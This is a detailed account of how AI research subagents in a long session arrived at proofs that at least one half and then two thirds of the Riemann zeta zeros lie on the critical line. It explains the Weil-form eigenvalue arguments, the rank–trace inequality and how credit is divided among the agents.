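The announcement misleadingly credits the group of thirteen with contributing ideas to the two agents that found the key arguments. The logs do not support this for most of them. The coordinator launched six of the thirteen after E2-pairs had started work, too late to influence either agent's brief. Another three were R1 and the two subagents that developed the control cases, but neither brief mentioned R1's density table or the control cases.

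Of the other four, only R4 clearly contributed an idea to either of the two. It supplied the formula and the obstacle that E2 started from. N6 supplied a tested version of the explicit formula and a table of 2,000 zeros. E2 also read the report of frontier-1, which had tried to carry over a theorem from geometry, but according to the notes in Anthropic's transcript, E2 used nothing specific from it. E2-kernel started five minutes before E2-pairs and worked alongside it on a different way to improve the one-half result.

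The group of thirty has the opposite problem. It includes D2, which failed to reconstruct a missing geometric quantity, but R4 borrowed D2's way of translating between geometry and the explicit formula, and E2 found a table of zeros in D2's files. D2 arguably did more for the result than frontier-1, which the long account places in the more successful group. The account describes the sorting as retrospective, and Alpöge and Furman call the five-group version "rough accounting".

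The total of eighteen is therefore a reasonable estimate, though some agents could be counted either way. It includes frontier-1, which made no visible contribution to the argument, and leaves out D2 and the two subagents behind the control cases. It also includes the eight referees that examined the one-half argument, the two-thirds argument or the draft paper, but not the five that checked results from other parts of the session.

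Seven agents supplied something in the proof itself: E2, E2-pairs and five referees whose repairs or formulations went into the session's draft. The other agents connected with the paper provided background, extensions, further checks or text. For instance, E2-kernel worked out the test function that raises the figure from two thirds to 67.25%, and E2-gen extended the argument to a wider family of functions.

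After the session's draft had circulated, further instances of Claude, not among the sixty, noticed that the same inequality raises the draft's figure for simple zeros on the critical line from one half to two thirds. The main theorem in its published form therefore depends on agents that neither breakdown includes.

### Launches, hours, commands and tokens

The coordinator launched sixty subagents, but only 58 ran because Sumner's interruption cancelled two. The sixty launches covered 59 separate assignments, because one subagent, CX, stalled and had to be replaced, and is counted twice.

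The count of sixty excludes eleven other agents, which would bring the total to 71 launches. Four were helpers that subagents launched. The other seven worked on a follow-up project on zero-density estimates, which began after the paper's final draft, and nothing from that project went into the paper.

Only some of the sixty agents were running at any one time. The coordinator's messages list five shortly after one in the morning on 4 August, six at about noon and four a few minutes later. Claude's version of the paper, which Alpöge and Furman later condensed, mentions twenty-three "concurrent" research agents in the early search. That matches the number of research agents that had run before the new directions of 3 August: eleven from the opening, six from the second wave, five from the ladder, and R2a. But those waves were hours apart, so the agents can't all have started together.

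The coordinator launched E2 about 21.5 hours into the 54-hour second session, and the final draft was ready at the 38-hour mark. The session then continued for about 16 more hours. Much of the work on Weil positivity probably took place in those last hours, because it built on measurements from R4v2, which was still running two hours before the draft was ready. E2 and E2-pairs, the two runs that produced the key arguments, each took a little over three and a half hours, together about seven of the first 38 hours.

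The published command counts differ because they cover different work. The announcement gives 2,400 shell commands for the subagents of the second session, while Appendix B of the paper gives "several thousand" commands and numerical checks for both sessions. The announcement's figure averages about 41 commands for each subagent that ran. The transcripts of the two most important runs show 48 commands for E2 and 20 for E2-pairs, so the average is plausible and neither run was unusually long by this measure.

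The published documents don't break down the 31 million output tokens by session. The thousand agents of the first session produced an unknown part of that total, so dividing it by sixty, which gives about half a million, doesn't give the average for the sixty subagents. There is also no figure for the number of tokens used on the one-half or two-thirds argument alone, because Anthropic removed the token counts from both transcripts.

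## The agent that reached one half

The coordinator launched E2 at 21:29 on 3 August and asked it for an upper limit on the number of zeros off the critical line. E2 found that the proposed method could not give one, and then used the same mathematical object to argue that at least half of the zeros are on the line.

### The Weil form

The assignment and the answer both concern the Weil form, which takes a test function *f* and returns a number, *W*(*f*). To compute it from the zeros, one takes the Fourier transform of *f*, written *h*, which measures how strongly *f* oscillates at each frequency, and evaluates *h* at the height of each zero. A zero on the critical line with height γ and multiplicity *m* contributes

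*m* |*h*(γ)|²

which is never negative.

An off-line pair contributes something different. If its two zeros are at height *t* and a distance δ from the line, the formula combines the values of *h* at the complex numbers *t* − *i*δ and *t* + *i*δ. If those values are *a* and *b*, the pair contributes

2*m* Re(*a* *b̄*) = (*m*/2) |*a* + *b*|² − (*m*/2) |*a* − *b*|²

where *b̄* is the complex conjugate of *b* and Re means the real part. One square has a plus sign and the other a minus sign, so some test functions make the contribution of the pair negative.

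Mathematicians describe this by counting positive and negative directions. The expression *x*² − *y*² has one of each, because it is positive along the *x*-axis and negative along the *y*-axis. Changing the coordinates does not alter these counts, a fact known as Sylvester's law of inertia. In the Weil form, each distinct zero on the line adds one positive direction, and each distinct pair of zeros off the line adds one of each. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, there are no negative directions.

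When one computes *W*(*f*) from the primes instead, and *f* is zero outside an interval of length *L*, only the prime powers up to *X* = *e*^*L* matter, and

*W*(*f*) = ∫ |*h*(τ)|² ν(τ) dτ

where ν is the density that R4 had used, with a small correction.

A computer can handle only finitely many test functions at a time, so E2 used copies of a single bump-shaped function, each tuned to a different height in a chosen window. It computed the Weil form on each pair of copies and put the values in a square matrix. Counting the matrix's positive and negative eigenvalues gives the number of positive and negative directions of the form within that family of test functions.

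### What the brief asked for

The brief in Anthropic's transcript gave some working rules and a reading list of files from R4, N6 and frontier-1. It then set out the idea to develop, which was to turn R4's negative eigenvalues into a limit on the number of off-line pairs.

The coordinator recalled a theorem of Lev Pontryagin, Mark Kreĭn and Heinz Langer. If a space has a finite number κ of negative directions, a self-adjoint operator on it has at most κ pairs of non-real eigenvalues. The coordinator compared zeros on the critical line to real eigenvalues, and pairs of zeros off the line to pairs of non-real eigenvalues.

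Suppose a window contains 1,000 simple zeros and a calculation from the primes allows at most 100 negative directions. Then at most 100 pairs of zeros, or 200 zeros, could lie off the line, so at least 800 would have to lie on it.

The coordinator set four tasks:

1. Prove that the number of negative directions of the whole Weil form equals the number of off-line pairs, counted with multiplicity. The coordinator believed that this was already a theorem but was unsure whose.
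2. Define a version of the count that uses only finitely many primes. Compute it for *X* from 100 to 1,000,000 and for heights from 100 to 10,000, and find out how fast it grows.
3. Find an upper limit on this count that can be proved from the primes, perhaps by counting how often ν changes sign.
4. Test for a danger. Cutting off the sum over primes makes ν dip below zero near the zeros, and if every dip produced a negative direction, the count would be about as large as the number of zeros and the limit would be useless.

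The coordinator also said in advance how it would interpret the ratio of negative directions to zeros. If the ratio settled at a constant below 1, the method might prove that a positive proportion of the zeros are on the line. If it shrank to zero, the method might give a stronger limit on the off-line zeros. A ratio close to 1 would mean the method was empty. E2 had to begin its final answer with "PONTRYAGIN ROUTE VIABLE", "EMPTY" or "PARTIAL".

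### A count that was always zero

E2 finished its reading at 21:36 and then logged nothing for 32 minutes, the longest silence of the run. It resumed at 22:09 and in about ten minutes wrote an outline, a proof for the first task and an argument that the second task was pointless. E2 had apparently worked most of this out during the silence, according to the notes in the transcript.

The proof needed one correction to the coordinator's conjecture. The number of negative directions equals the number of *distinct* off-line pairs, because the multiplicity *m* only changes the size of the two squares without adding new ones. E2 suspected that the result was already known. Alpöge and Furman credit the observation that negative directions count off-line pairs to a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri.

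The second task failed because all the zeros at those heights are known to be on the line. The Weil form there is a sum of positive squares, so it has no negative directions. E2 wrote that the quantity was "IDENTICALLY ZERO in every computable range" and added, "There is nothing to fit." A nonzero value would have disproved the Riemann hypothesis. The coordinator could have predicted the result from the published verification of the zeros, without asking for a computation.

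The dips in ν were real but harmless. Each is about 1/log *X* wide, too narrow for test functions that use primes up to *X* to resolve, so these functions average each dip with the positive values around it.

A count of zero at low heights might not have ruled out a useful theorem about greater heights. The more basic problem was that the matrix gives a lower bound on the number of off-line pairs, and the coordinator wanted an upper bound. A matrix built from only some of the test functions can miss negative directions but cannot create new ones, so if it has five negative eigenvalues, there are at least five off-line pairs and possibly many more.

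To get an upper limit, E2 needed to prove that every off-line pair produces its own negative eigenvalue. It sketched a proof for a pair that is isolated from other off-line zeros, provided that log *X* is at least a constant times √(log *t*)/δ. The proof therefore needs a very large number of primes when the pair is close to the critical line, where δ is small. E2 could not extend it to pairs that may have other off-line zeros nearby, because those zeros can cancel the negative contribution.

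Pairs that are close together can also share a single negative eigenvalue. E2 added five artificial off-line pairs to a list of true zeros and varied the distance between them. The matrix had five negative eigenvalues when the pairs were well separated but only one when they were very close together. E2 concluded that detecting every pair would take about as many test functions as there are zeros. At that size, the only bound it could prove on the number of negative eigenvalues was the trivial one, the number of rows in the matrix.

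### The extra column

E2 still carried out the computation. Its first matrix, built from the primes up to 1,000, agreed to about one part in a million with the same matrix built from known zeros. Even so, the program counted 33 negative eigenvalues. When E2 recounted them from the original matrix, without first converting it to different coordinates, all 33 disappeared. The conversion had probably magnified small rounding errors.

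At 22:31 E2 launched the main experiment. The script compared the true number of negative eigenvalues with the number estimated from the dips in ν. In a column that the coordinator had not asked for, it also calculated the fraction of the eigenvalues that must be positive, given only their sum and the sum of their squares. E2 could calculate both sums from the primes.

The table below gives the results for heights from 50 to 1,000, where there are 639 zeros. The last column converts E2's fraction into a number of eigenvalues.

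| Primes up to | Rows in the matrix | Negative eigenvalues suggested by the dips | Actual negative eigenvalues | Actual positive eigenvalues | Positive eigenvalues guaranteed by the two sums |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 558 | 116 | 0 | 540 | 451 |
| 1,000 | 836 | 276 | 0 | 641 | 548 |
| 10,000 | 1,115 | 425 | 0 | 642 | 586 |
| 100,000 | 1,393 | 567 | 0 | 640 | 605 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,672 | 709 | 0 | 641 | 615 |

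The remaining eigenvalues were zero to within the precision of the calculation. E2 also found no negative eigenvalues in a second window, at heights from 1,400 to 2,400.

The last column, which E2 included 77 minutes before it wrote down the proof, contains half of that proof. E2 may have included it for the coordinator's original purpose, since a lower limit on the number of positive eigenvalues also limits how many can be negative. Or it may already have had the other use in mind. The log does not show which, because E2's private reasoning is missing.

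### Counting positive directions instead

At 23:48 E2 added a section titled "THE DUAL USE OF INERTIA" to its notes. There E2 proposed counting positive eigenvalues instead of negative ones.

Looking at only some of the test functions had defeated the original plan, but now it helped. It can hide positive directions but cannot create them, so the zeros must supply at least as many positive directions as the matrix has positive eigenvalues. E2 therefore did not need to show that every zero was visible in the matrix.

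A positive direction can come from a zero on the line or from a pair of zeros off the line, but each pair supplies only one. If every zero were off the line, there would be at most half as many positive directions as zeros. Any positive directions beyond that half must therefore come from zeros on the line.

E2 then needed to prove that there are enough positive eigenvalues, and the two sums from its extra column were sufficient.

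### One half, with numbers

In this example, a window high up the critical strip contains 1,200 zeros, and there are 1,200 test functions. E2's argument applies in the limit of great heights, so the figures below omit errors that become negligible in that limit.

The first sum is the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues. With a suitable scale, every zero adds 1 to the trace, whether or not it is on the line, so the trace is 1,200. The second is the squared norm, the sum of the squares of the eigenvalues, which also equals the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries. It is 1,600.

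Of the 1,600 in the squared norm, 1,200 comes from the smooth part of the density ν and 400 from the waves from the prime powers. Squaring the sum of the waves multiplies each wave by itself and by every other wave. The products of waves with themselves add up to the 400, by a standard estimate that follows from the prime number theorem. E2 showed that the products of different waves, which oscillate, almost cancel, using an inequality that Hugh Montgomery and Robert Vaughan published in 1974.

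Now let *n* be the number of positive eigenvalues and *S* their sum. Negative eigenvalues can only lower the trace, so *S* is at least 1,200. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of a sum of *n* numbers is at most *n* times the sum of their squares. Therefore *S*² ≤ 1,600*n*, and

*n* ≥ 1,200² / 1,600 = 900

To see why fewer would not be enough, suppose there were only 800 positive eigenvalues. They would need to average 1.5 to add up to 1,200. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all exactly 1.5, and even then it is 1,800, which is more than the 1,600 the primes allow.

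The last step counts zeros. Let *a* be the number of distinct zeros on the line and *p* the number of distinct off-line pairs. The 900 positive eigenvalues require at least 900 positive directions, while the window contains only 1,200 zeros:

*a* + *p* ≥ 900

*a* + 2*p* ≤ 1,200

Subtracting the first line from the second gives *p* ≤ 300. The first line then gives *a* ≥ 600, so at least half of the 1,200 zeros are on the critical line. No stronger bound follows from these two conditions alone, because 600 zeros on the critical line and 300 pairs off it would satisfy both exactly.

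A double zero on the line also counts as two zeros but contributes only one positive direction. The same subtraction therefore shows that at least 600 zeros are both simple and on the line. E2 claimed only that they were distinct.

Zeros outside the window also affect the matrix. E2 showed that their total effect is very small and counted only eigenvalues larger than that effect.

### Why the Riemann hypothesis was not needed

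E2 recognised that its calculation of the squared norm was essentially the one in Montgomery's 1973 work. Montgomery had relied on nonnegative terms, but E2 allowed some terms to be negative and used only the number of positive directions that each zero or pair can contribute.

If the hypothesis is true, there are no off-line pairs, and 900 positive eigenvalues mean at least 900 distinct zeros, three quarters of the total. Mathematicians already knew this conditional result. Without the hypothesis, some of the 900 positive directions could belong to pairs, and the bound drops from three quarters to 2 × 3/4 − 1 = 1/2.

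The result also depends on how many primes the calculation uses. If the window runs from height *T* to 2*T*, E2 wrote the limit on the primes as *X* = (*T*/2π)^λ. The guaranteed number of positive eigenvalues, as a share of the zeros, is then

λ / (1 + λ²/3)

At λ = 1 the share is three quarters. The argument gives a result about the line only if the share is more than one half, which happens when λ is above 3 − √6, or about 0.55. Beyond λ = 1, the products of different waves no longer have to cancel, and E2 would have needed unproved conjectures about pairs of primes.

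### Testing the argument

The first test, a few minutes after E2 wrote the argument down, looked bad. For heights from 300 to 600 and λ = 0.6, the formula predicted that about 7% of the zeros would be guaranteed to lie on the line. E2 got −93% with one bump shape and −18.5% with another. A negative percentage means only that the calculation guarantees nothing, so these results did not contradict the theorem. The first bump shape gave a poor estimate of the positive eigenvalues. With the second, that estimate was good, but the window was so short that zeros just outside it had too much influence.

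E2 rewrote the script and moved to heights from 600 to 1,200. At λ = 1 it obtained a guarantee of 23%, still well below the predicted 50%. The guarantee fell short because the calculation had to allow for 598 zeros in and around the window, although only 472 were inside it. This edge effect is much smaller higher up, where windows contain many more zeros.

E2 checked the counting step by running it on the true zeros and on invented ones, then comparing the number of zeros it guaranteed on the line with the number there. With the true zeros, the calculation guaranteed 127 on the line, and there were 504. When E2 left only a quarter of the zeros on the line, or none, the result was negative. The calculation never guaranteed more zeros on the line than there were.

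The most direct test of the predicted three quarters used no zeros. E2 computed the trace and the squared norm from the primes, then divided the resulting number of positive eigenvalues by the expected number of zeros. The ratio was 0.766 for heights from 9,000 to 10,000, 0.762 for 48,000 to 50,000, and 0.757 just below one million. It moved closer to 0.750, the prediction for very large heights, as the height increased.

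These figures are good evidence that E2 had evaluated the squared norm correctly. They do not test the argument from positive eigenvalues to zeros on the line, and they add nothing new about the zeros at those heights, which were already known to be on the line.

### E2's list of possible errors

At 00:33 E2 began a separate version of the proof, "written for hostile refereeing". It noted that a bound of one half would beat every unconditional record it knew of and that "maximal suspicion is warranted". Fifteen minutes later it listed the possible weak points, starting with the one that worried it most:

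1. The result seemed "Too strong to be new". The argument was short and used tools from the 1970s, so either somebody had already found it or it contained an error that E2 could not see.
2. The density ν can be very large near the edges of the window, and a complete proof would need a careful estimate there.
3. The estimate for the products of different waves was not clearly strong enough at exactly λ = 1. E2 proposed to prove the theorem for every λ below 1 and then let λ approach 1.
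4. The proof needed smooth bumps and a margin around the window, which E2 considered routine.

E2 thought only the first could destroy the result. The closest work it remembered was by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh. It recalled that they had not deduced any proportion of zeros on the line, probably because their approach needed positive terms.

The list was useful but incomplete. Referees later found a false statement, not on E2's list, about the overlaps between the test functions, and repaired it without changing the one half. E2 also wrote that the method could not go beyond one half without new information about pairs of primes or "a genuinely new positivity input". The next day, E2-pairs went beyond one half with the same calculation from the primes.

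E2's "PARTIAL" verdict to the coordinator covered two outcomes. The assigned method was empty, and the one-half theorem was a claim that needed referees.

### Who supplied what

The coordinator told E2 to take finite pieces of the Weil form, compute them from the primes and count their directions. It also supplied the conjecture about off-line pairs, which was correct except for the multiplicity. According to Anthropic's long account, it recalled the Pontryagin theory from memory, since the term appeared only once in what it had read during the session, in an unrelated use.

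The coordinator also set the goal. In the third task of the brief, it asked whether the method could "REPRODUCE a positive-proportion result". It did not ask for a new record, and said that even a worse constant than the existing ones would be worth a lot. This task contradicts the statement in Alpöge and Furman's appendix that this line of work "was not aimed at proportions of zeros".

E2 supplied the mechanism. It counted positive directions, used the fact that the two zeros in an off-line pair account for only one positive direction, and proved from two sums that there are enough such directions. None of this was in the brief as a way to bound the zeros. According to the notes in Anthropic's transcript, a text search of the files on E2's reading list found no mention of Montgomery, pair correlation or the law of inertia.

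As far as Alpöge and Furman know, E2 was the first to combine a count of positive directions with Montgomery's calculation with primes. E2 did not invent the individual tools. Bombieri had already counted negative directions, and the Cauchy–Schwarz step was standard.

The coordinator's brief pointed E2 in the wrong direction but contained the fact E2 needed. It described each off-line pair as "hyperbolic", meaning that the pair has one positive square and one negative square. The coordinator had planned to use only the negative square.

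## The step from one half to two thirds

On the morning of 4 August, after the one-half argument had passed its first referees, Sumner asked the coordinator to raise the bound to two thirds. Montgomery had reached that figure in 1973 by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. E2 had guaranteed 900 positive directions for every 1,200 zeros, but an off-line pair contains two zeros and supplies only one positive direction, so only 600 of the zeros had to be on the line. According to Anthropic's long account, the coordinator saw two ways to reach two thirds without assuming the hypothesis. It could look for test functions that guaranteed more than 900 positive directions, or for some property of the off-line pairs that reduced the shortfall they caused.

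It gave the first task to a subagent called E2-kernel, and five minutes later it gave the second to E2-pairs. Within the hour it also launched E2-HL, which examined whether the primes could supply more information about the eigenvalues than the two sums E2 had used.

### Better test functions and higher powers

E2's test functions all had the same shape, flat with smoothed ends. E2-kernel looked for a better one. The coordinator's brief already contained the quantity to maximise, the differential equation for the best shape and a guess that the solution was a cosine. E2-kernel had the exact answer in its code nineteen minutes after launch.

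In the example of 1,200 zeros, the cosine shape raises the smooth part of the squared norm from 1,200 to about 1,207 but lowers the prime part from 400 to about 386, so the total falls from 1,600 to 1,593. E2's argument then guarantees 904 positive directions, which puts 608 zeros (50.66%) on the line instead of 600. No other shape gives a higher percentage.

E2 had used the sum of the eigenvalues and the sum of their squares. E2-HL examined whether higher moments, such as the sums of cubes and fourth powers, could narrow the possibilities further, and proved that this approach cannot work without unproved assumptions. To calculate the sum of fourth powers, one can use only the primes up to about √*T*, and the matrix then has fewer rows than half the number of zeros. For 1,200 zeros, E2's argument needs more than 600 positive eigenvalues to establish anything, but a matrix with fewer than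 600 rows cannot have that many.

The sum of cubes is available for a longer range of primes, but E2-pairs found that knowing it does not raise the minimum number of positive eigenvalues. A few very large eigenvalues could make the sum of cubes arbitrarily large while hardly changing the other two sums. A limit on the largest eigenvalue would change this, but nobody could prove a strong enough one at the time.

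In its own version of the paper, which Alpöge and Furman later condensed, Claude calculated how much unproved conjectures about pairs of primes would raise the proportion. If the conjectures gave the sum of fourth powers, the proportion would rise to 13/18, or about 72%. If they also gave the sums of all higher powers, it would reach 100%.

After these reports the coordinator told Sumner that two thirds depended entirely on E2-pairs.

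### The brief for E2-pairs

The first task in the brief was to check some algebra for E2-pairs. The eigenvalues are scaled so that an isolated simple zero on the critical line gives an eigenvalue of 1. An isolated off-line pair then gives two eigenvalues, 1 + *A* and 1 − *A*, where *A* is close to 1 for a pair near the line and grows with distance from it. These add up to 2, the same total as for two isolated simple zeros on the line.

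When the pair is very close to the line, its eigenvalues are almost exactly 2 and 0, as they would be for a double zero on the line. The coordinator called this "the true enemy". A method that cannot detect double zeros cannot detect such a pair either, so the coordinator did not expect to do better than Montgomery, whose argument also had to allow for double zeros.

The brief then explained what E2's argument had lost. Suppose that all 1,200 zeros are on the line and do not affect one another. The eigenvalues are then the multiplicities, which are whole numbers. Two simple zeros contribute 2 to the sum of squares, while a double zero contributes 4. A total of 1,600 allows at most 200 double zeros, which leaves 800 simple ones and makes 1,000 distinct zeros in all. E2 had guaranteed only 900 positive directions because its calculation allowed every eigenvalue to be 4/3, which is not a whole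 number.

If E2-pairs could prove there were 1,000 positive directions, E2's subtraction would give 2 × 1,000 − 1,200 = 800 zeros on the line, which is exactly two thirds of 1,200. The coordinator marked this "EXACTLY THE TARGET".

The coordinator did not expect the whole-number argument to hold, however. Zeros that are close together affect one another's contributions, so the eigenvalues of the real matrix can take any value. The coordinator therefore judged the property "robustly false" and recommended higher moments, the route that E2-HL closed, as "the promising unconditional lever".

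In the brief, the coordinator also came close to the argument that E2-pairs later used. It noted that (*x* − 1)² is never negative, whether or not *x* is a whole number, and applied this fact to all the positive eigenvalues. This gave at least 800 positive directions, fewer than the 900 that E2 already had, so the coordinator dropped the idea. E2-pairs applied the same fact only to the zeros on the line.

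### Experiments that contradicted the brief

The coordinator launched E2-pairs at about 08:40 UTC. E2-pairs read four files containing E2's proof, two referees' verdicts and an independent derivation of the two sums. It then logged nothing for 91 minutes.

The experiments that followed took about an hour. E2-pairs first confirmed the coordinator's algebra on invented zeros. In one test, a pair at a distance of 0.2 from the line gave eigenvalues of about 2.197 and −0.197. E2-pairs also found that a pair and a nearby zero on the line can partly cancel, so the squared norm of the whole matrix may be smaller than the sum of the separate contributions. Any proof that added up a separate contribution from each pair would therefore fail.

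E2-pairs next had a program search for the smallest possible squared norm for fixed numbers of on-line zeros and off-line pairs, which could interact in any way. It tried thirteen combinations of these numbers, with forty random starting points each. In every case the minimum was 1 for each on-line zero plus 4 for each pair. For four on-line zeros and two pairs the minimum was 12, although the inequality E2 had used would have allowed 10.67.

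The whole-number pattern held despite the interactions, at least in this simplified model. The arrangement that limited E2's argument, with every eigenvalue equal to 4/3, could not occur.

Explaining the pattern was harder. E2-pairs tried several inequalities that gave each pair a term based on the square of its trace, but the computer found counterexamples to all of them. The counterexamples suggested that the term should be proportional to the trace itself. E2-pairs then wrote an inequality about totals instead of individual pairs. To search for a counterexample, it ran an optimiser from 400 random starting points. The optimiser reached equality but never violated the inequality.

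A little over three hours after its launch, E2-pairs saved a cleaner version to disk with a five-line proof.

### The rank–trace inequality

The inequality concerns a matrix that is the sum of two parts, *P* and *Q*. In this application *P* contains the contributions of the zeros on the line, and *Q* those of the off-line pairs. The inequality is

*r* ≥ 2 tr *P* + 4 tr *Q* − 4*b* − ‖*P* + *Q*‖²

The symbols have the following meanings:

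- *r* is the rank of *P*, the number of its eigenvalues that are not zero. *P* has no negative eigenvalues, and its rank is at most the number of distinct zeros on the line.
- tr *P* and tr *Q* are the traces of the two parts.
- *b* is an upper limit on the number of positive eigenvalues of *Q*. Each off-line pair supplies at most one, so *b* can be the number of distinct pairs.
- ‖*P* + *Q*‖² is the squared norm of the whole matrix, which E2 had already computed from the primes.

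In the version that Alpöge and Furman print, the proof uses two facts about ordinary numbers:

*x*² ≥ 2*x* − 1

*x*² ≥ 4*x* − 4

Both inequalities hold because (*x* − 1)² and (*x* − 2)² cannot be negative. The first becomes an equality at *x* = 1, the eigenvalue of an isolated simple zero on the line, and the second at *x* = 2, the eigenvalue of a pair very close to the line.

The inequality follows quickly if *P* and *Q* act on separate directions. The squared norm is then the sum of the squares of all their eigenvalues. Since *x*² ≥ 2*x* − 1, the *r* nonzero eigenvalues of *P* contribute at least 2 tr *P* − *r*. Since *x*² ≥ 4*x* − 4 and *Q* has at most *b* positive eigenvalues, *Q* contributes at least 4 tr *Q* − 4*b*. This bound still holds if *Q* has negative eigenvalues, because they lower its trace but have positive squares. Adding the two bounds and rearranging gives the inequality.

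In general *P* and *Q* overlap. Overlap with the positive part of *Q* only increases the squared norm, but *P* and the negative part can cancel, which was the danger E2-pairs had seen in its experiments. John von Neumann's trace inequality limits this cancellation by implying that it is greatest when the two parts line up, with their eigenvalues matched in order from largest to smallest.

In that worst case, an eigenvalue *p* of *P* and a negative eigenvalue −*n* of *Q* combine into *p* − *n*, whose square is at least 2*p* − 1 − 2*n*. The loss from cancellation is therefore at most 2*n*. But the same negative eigenvalue lowers 4 tr *Q* by 4*n*, which more than offsets this loss.

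### An interrupted run

Four minutes after E2-pairs saved the proof, an infrastructure error stopped the agent mid-sentence, before it had written down what the inequality implied about the zeros.

The coordinator opened E2-pairs' directory and found the file. It called the inequality "the most important thing to happen tonight" and checked the proof line by line. Seven minutes after the interruption, it resumed E2-pairs, which still had its earlier work in memory. It also launched referees X and Y to examine the inequality.

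The message that resumed E2-pairs contains the first written statement that the inequality leads to two thirds. The coordinator attached a seven-point checklist for a complete derivation. One point was to prove that each off-line pair contributes almost exactly 2 to the trace, which would have been awkward for pairs near the ends of the window. E2-pairs saw that only the total mattered, skipped that step, and finished the derivation in eleven minutes.

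### Eight hundred of 1,200 zeros

In the example with 1,200 zeros, the trace of the whole matrix is 1,200 and its squared norm is 1,600. Since tr *P* and tr *Q* add up to 1,200, tr *Q* can be replaced with 1,200 − tr *P*. The inequality becomes

*r* ≥ 4,800 − 2(tr *P* + 2*b*) − 1,600

Each zero on the line adds at most 1 to tr *P*, and each off-line pair accounts for at least two of the 1,200 zeros. So tr *P* + 2*b* is at most 1,200, and

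*r* ≥ 4,800 − 2,400 − 1,600 = 800

At least 800 of the 1,200 zeros, or two thirds, are therefore distinct zeros on the critical line.

E2's argument could not exclude an arrangement with 600 simple zeros on the line and 300 pairs just off it. The new inequality excludes it because each of those pairs contributes at least 4 to the squared norm, which would then be at least 600 + 4 × 300 = 1,800. With 800 simple zeros and 200 pairs, the minimum is exactly 1,600.

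The cosine shape that E2-kernel had found lowers the squared norm to 1,593, and 4,800 − 2,400 − 1,593 = 807, which is 67.25% of the zeros. E2-kernel had reported the figure 0.6725 that morning, when it recognised a constant of Montgomery and Taylor, but there was then no way to turn it into a statement about the critical line. The coordinator combined the two results when it ordered a revision of the paper.

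If the calculation uses fewer primes, up to (*T*/2π)^λ with λ below 1, the guaranteed proportion is

2 − 1/λ − λ/3

At λ = 0.9 this is 58.9%, compared with 41.7% from E2's argument.

E2-pairs tested the new bound on the known zeros at heights from 1,000 to 2,000, all of which are on the line. The bound guaranteed that 61% to 63% of them were on the line, compared with 38% to 40% for E2's method. A sharper test used an invented set of 855 zeros arranged close to the worst case, with 571 on the line. The new method guaranteed 463 and E2's guaranteed 308. In none of E2-pairs' tests did the new method guarantee more zeros on the line than there actually were.

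E2-pairs proved two thirds only for distinct zeros on the line and described its method as giving just one third for simple zeros. Later instances of Claude raised the one third to two thirds by regrouping the same terms.

### What the inequality replaces in Montgomery's argument

Montgomery's 1973 argument starts with a sum over all pairs of zeros, including each zero paired with itself. Each pair has a weight of roughly

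(sin *x* / *x*)²

where *x* is proportional to the difference between the two heights. The weight is 1 when the heights are equal and becomes small when they are far apart. Montgomery calculated the whole sum from the primes, and for 1,200 zeros it comes to 1,600.

If the Riemann hypothesis is true, *x* is a real number and no weight is negative. Montgomery could therefore discard all the terms for zeros at different heights, and the rest would add up to at most 1,600. A zero of multiplicity *m* appears *m* times in the list and pairs with itself in *m*² ways, so the sum of *m*² over the distinct zeros is at most 1,600.

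A simple zero contributes 1 to this sum. A multiple zero contributes at least 2*m*, since *m*² is at least 2*m* when *m* is 2 or more. If there are *s* simple zeros, then

*s* + 2(1,200 − *s*) ≤ 1,600

and *s* is at least 800. Montgomery had shown that two thirds of the zeros are simple, provided that they are all on the line.

When some zeros are off the line, *x* can be a complex number and its weight can be negative, so discarding terms could increase the sum.

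The whole sum is 1,600 even then, and Claude's proof relies on this. Alpöge and Furman credit Aryan's 2022 paper with making this explicit for the weight above. In 2024, Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh proved that Montgomery's formula for a whole family of weights also holds for zeros anywhere in the strip. But to get the proportion of two thirds from these formulas, mathematicians had to assume that all the zeros were within a distance of the line that shrinks faster than 1/log *T*.

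E2's squared norm is the same sum as Aryan's, apart from the choice of smoothing, so the calculation with primes was already in the literature. E2 downloaded neither Aryan's paper nor the 2024 paper, and worked out the sum itself with tools it remembered. E2-pairs learned of the match with the 2024 paper from a referee's verdict. Claude's draft credited the 2024 paper with the result, and Alpöge and Furman corrected this to give Aryan priority.

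E2-pairs's new step was to treat the whole sum as the squared norm of a matrix and use the eigenvalues where Montgomery had used multiplicities. It discarded no terms, so it did not need them to be positive. Montgomery's step is often written *m*² ≥ 2*m* − 1. The corresponding inequality for eigenvalues, *x*² ≥ 2*x* − 1, holds for every real number, including the non-integer eigenvalues that interactions between zeros can produce.

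### Why the method stops near 68%

Very different arrangements of zeros can give the same trace and squared norm. If all 1,200 zeros are simple and on the line, the squared norm exceeds 1,200 by 400 because neighbouring zeros overlap. If 200 pairs lie just off the line and nothing overlaps, the pairs produce the same excess. An argument based on these two numbers alone therefore cannot guarantee more than 800 zeros on the line.

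Changing the shape of the test functions gives slightly different sums, and the cosine is the best shape for this inequality. Another argument might combine information from many shapes. After the session, Eric Easley established a limit on what any such argument could achieve, and Stephen McAleer sharpened it. The limit applies to every method that uses Montgomery's sums only in the range where mathematicians can calculate them unconditionally and that would work equally well for any arrangement of zeros with the same sums.

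The limit comes from an explicit random pattern of points that repeats every 256 positions. The pattern matches, to within a tiny error, the sums that the primes determine in this range, but only about 68.18% of its points are simple and on the line. A method that guaranteed 70% from the same information would be wrong about this pattern. The published bound of 67.25% is therefore less than one percentage point below the most that any method using only this information can prove.

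Going further by this route would require knowing Montgomery's sums beyond λ = 1. Claude estimated in its version of the paper that a bound of 70% would require them up to about λ = 1.04, a bound of 80% up to 1.26, and a bound of 90% up to 1.70. The value 1.04 is only slightly outside the known range, but any extension past 1 requires information about pairs of primes that the existing proof does not need.

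### Credit for the two-thirds argument

Anthropic's account divides the credit for this step between the coordinator and E2-pairs. The coordinator supplied the comparison with Montgomery's whole numbers and the calculation from five sixths to two thirds, correctly diagnosed what E2 had lost, and named the rank–trace inequality. The coordinator apparently derived the five-sixths figure itself while writing the brief. A literature agent had recorded the same figure about four hours earlier, but in a file the coordinator never opened.

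E2-pairs supplied the inequality and its proof, against the advice in the brief. The coordinator had suggested several standard results about eigenvalues, but not von Neumann's, which does not appear in the logs before E2-pairs' report. The coordinator had not proposed a bound on the rank of the on-line part either.

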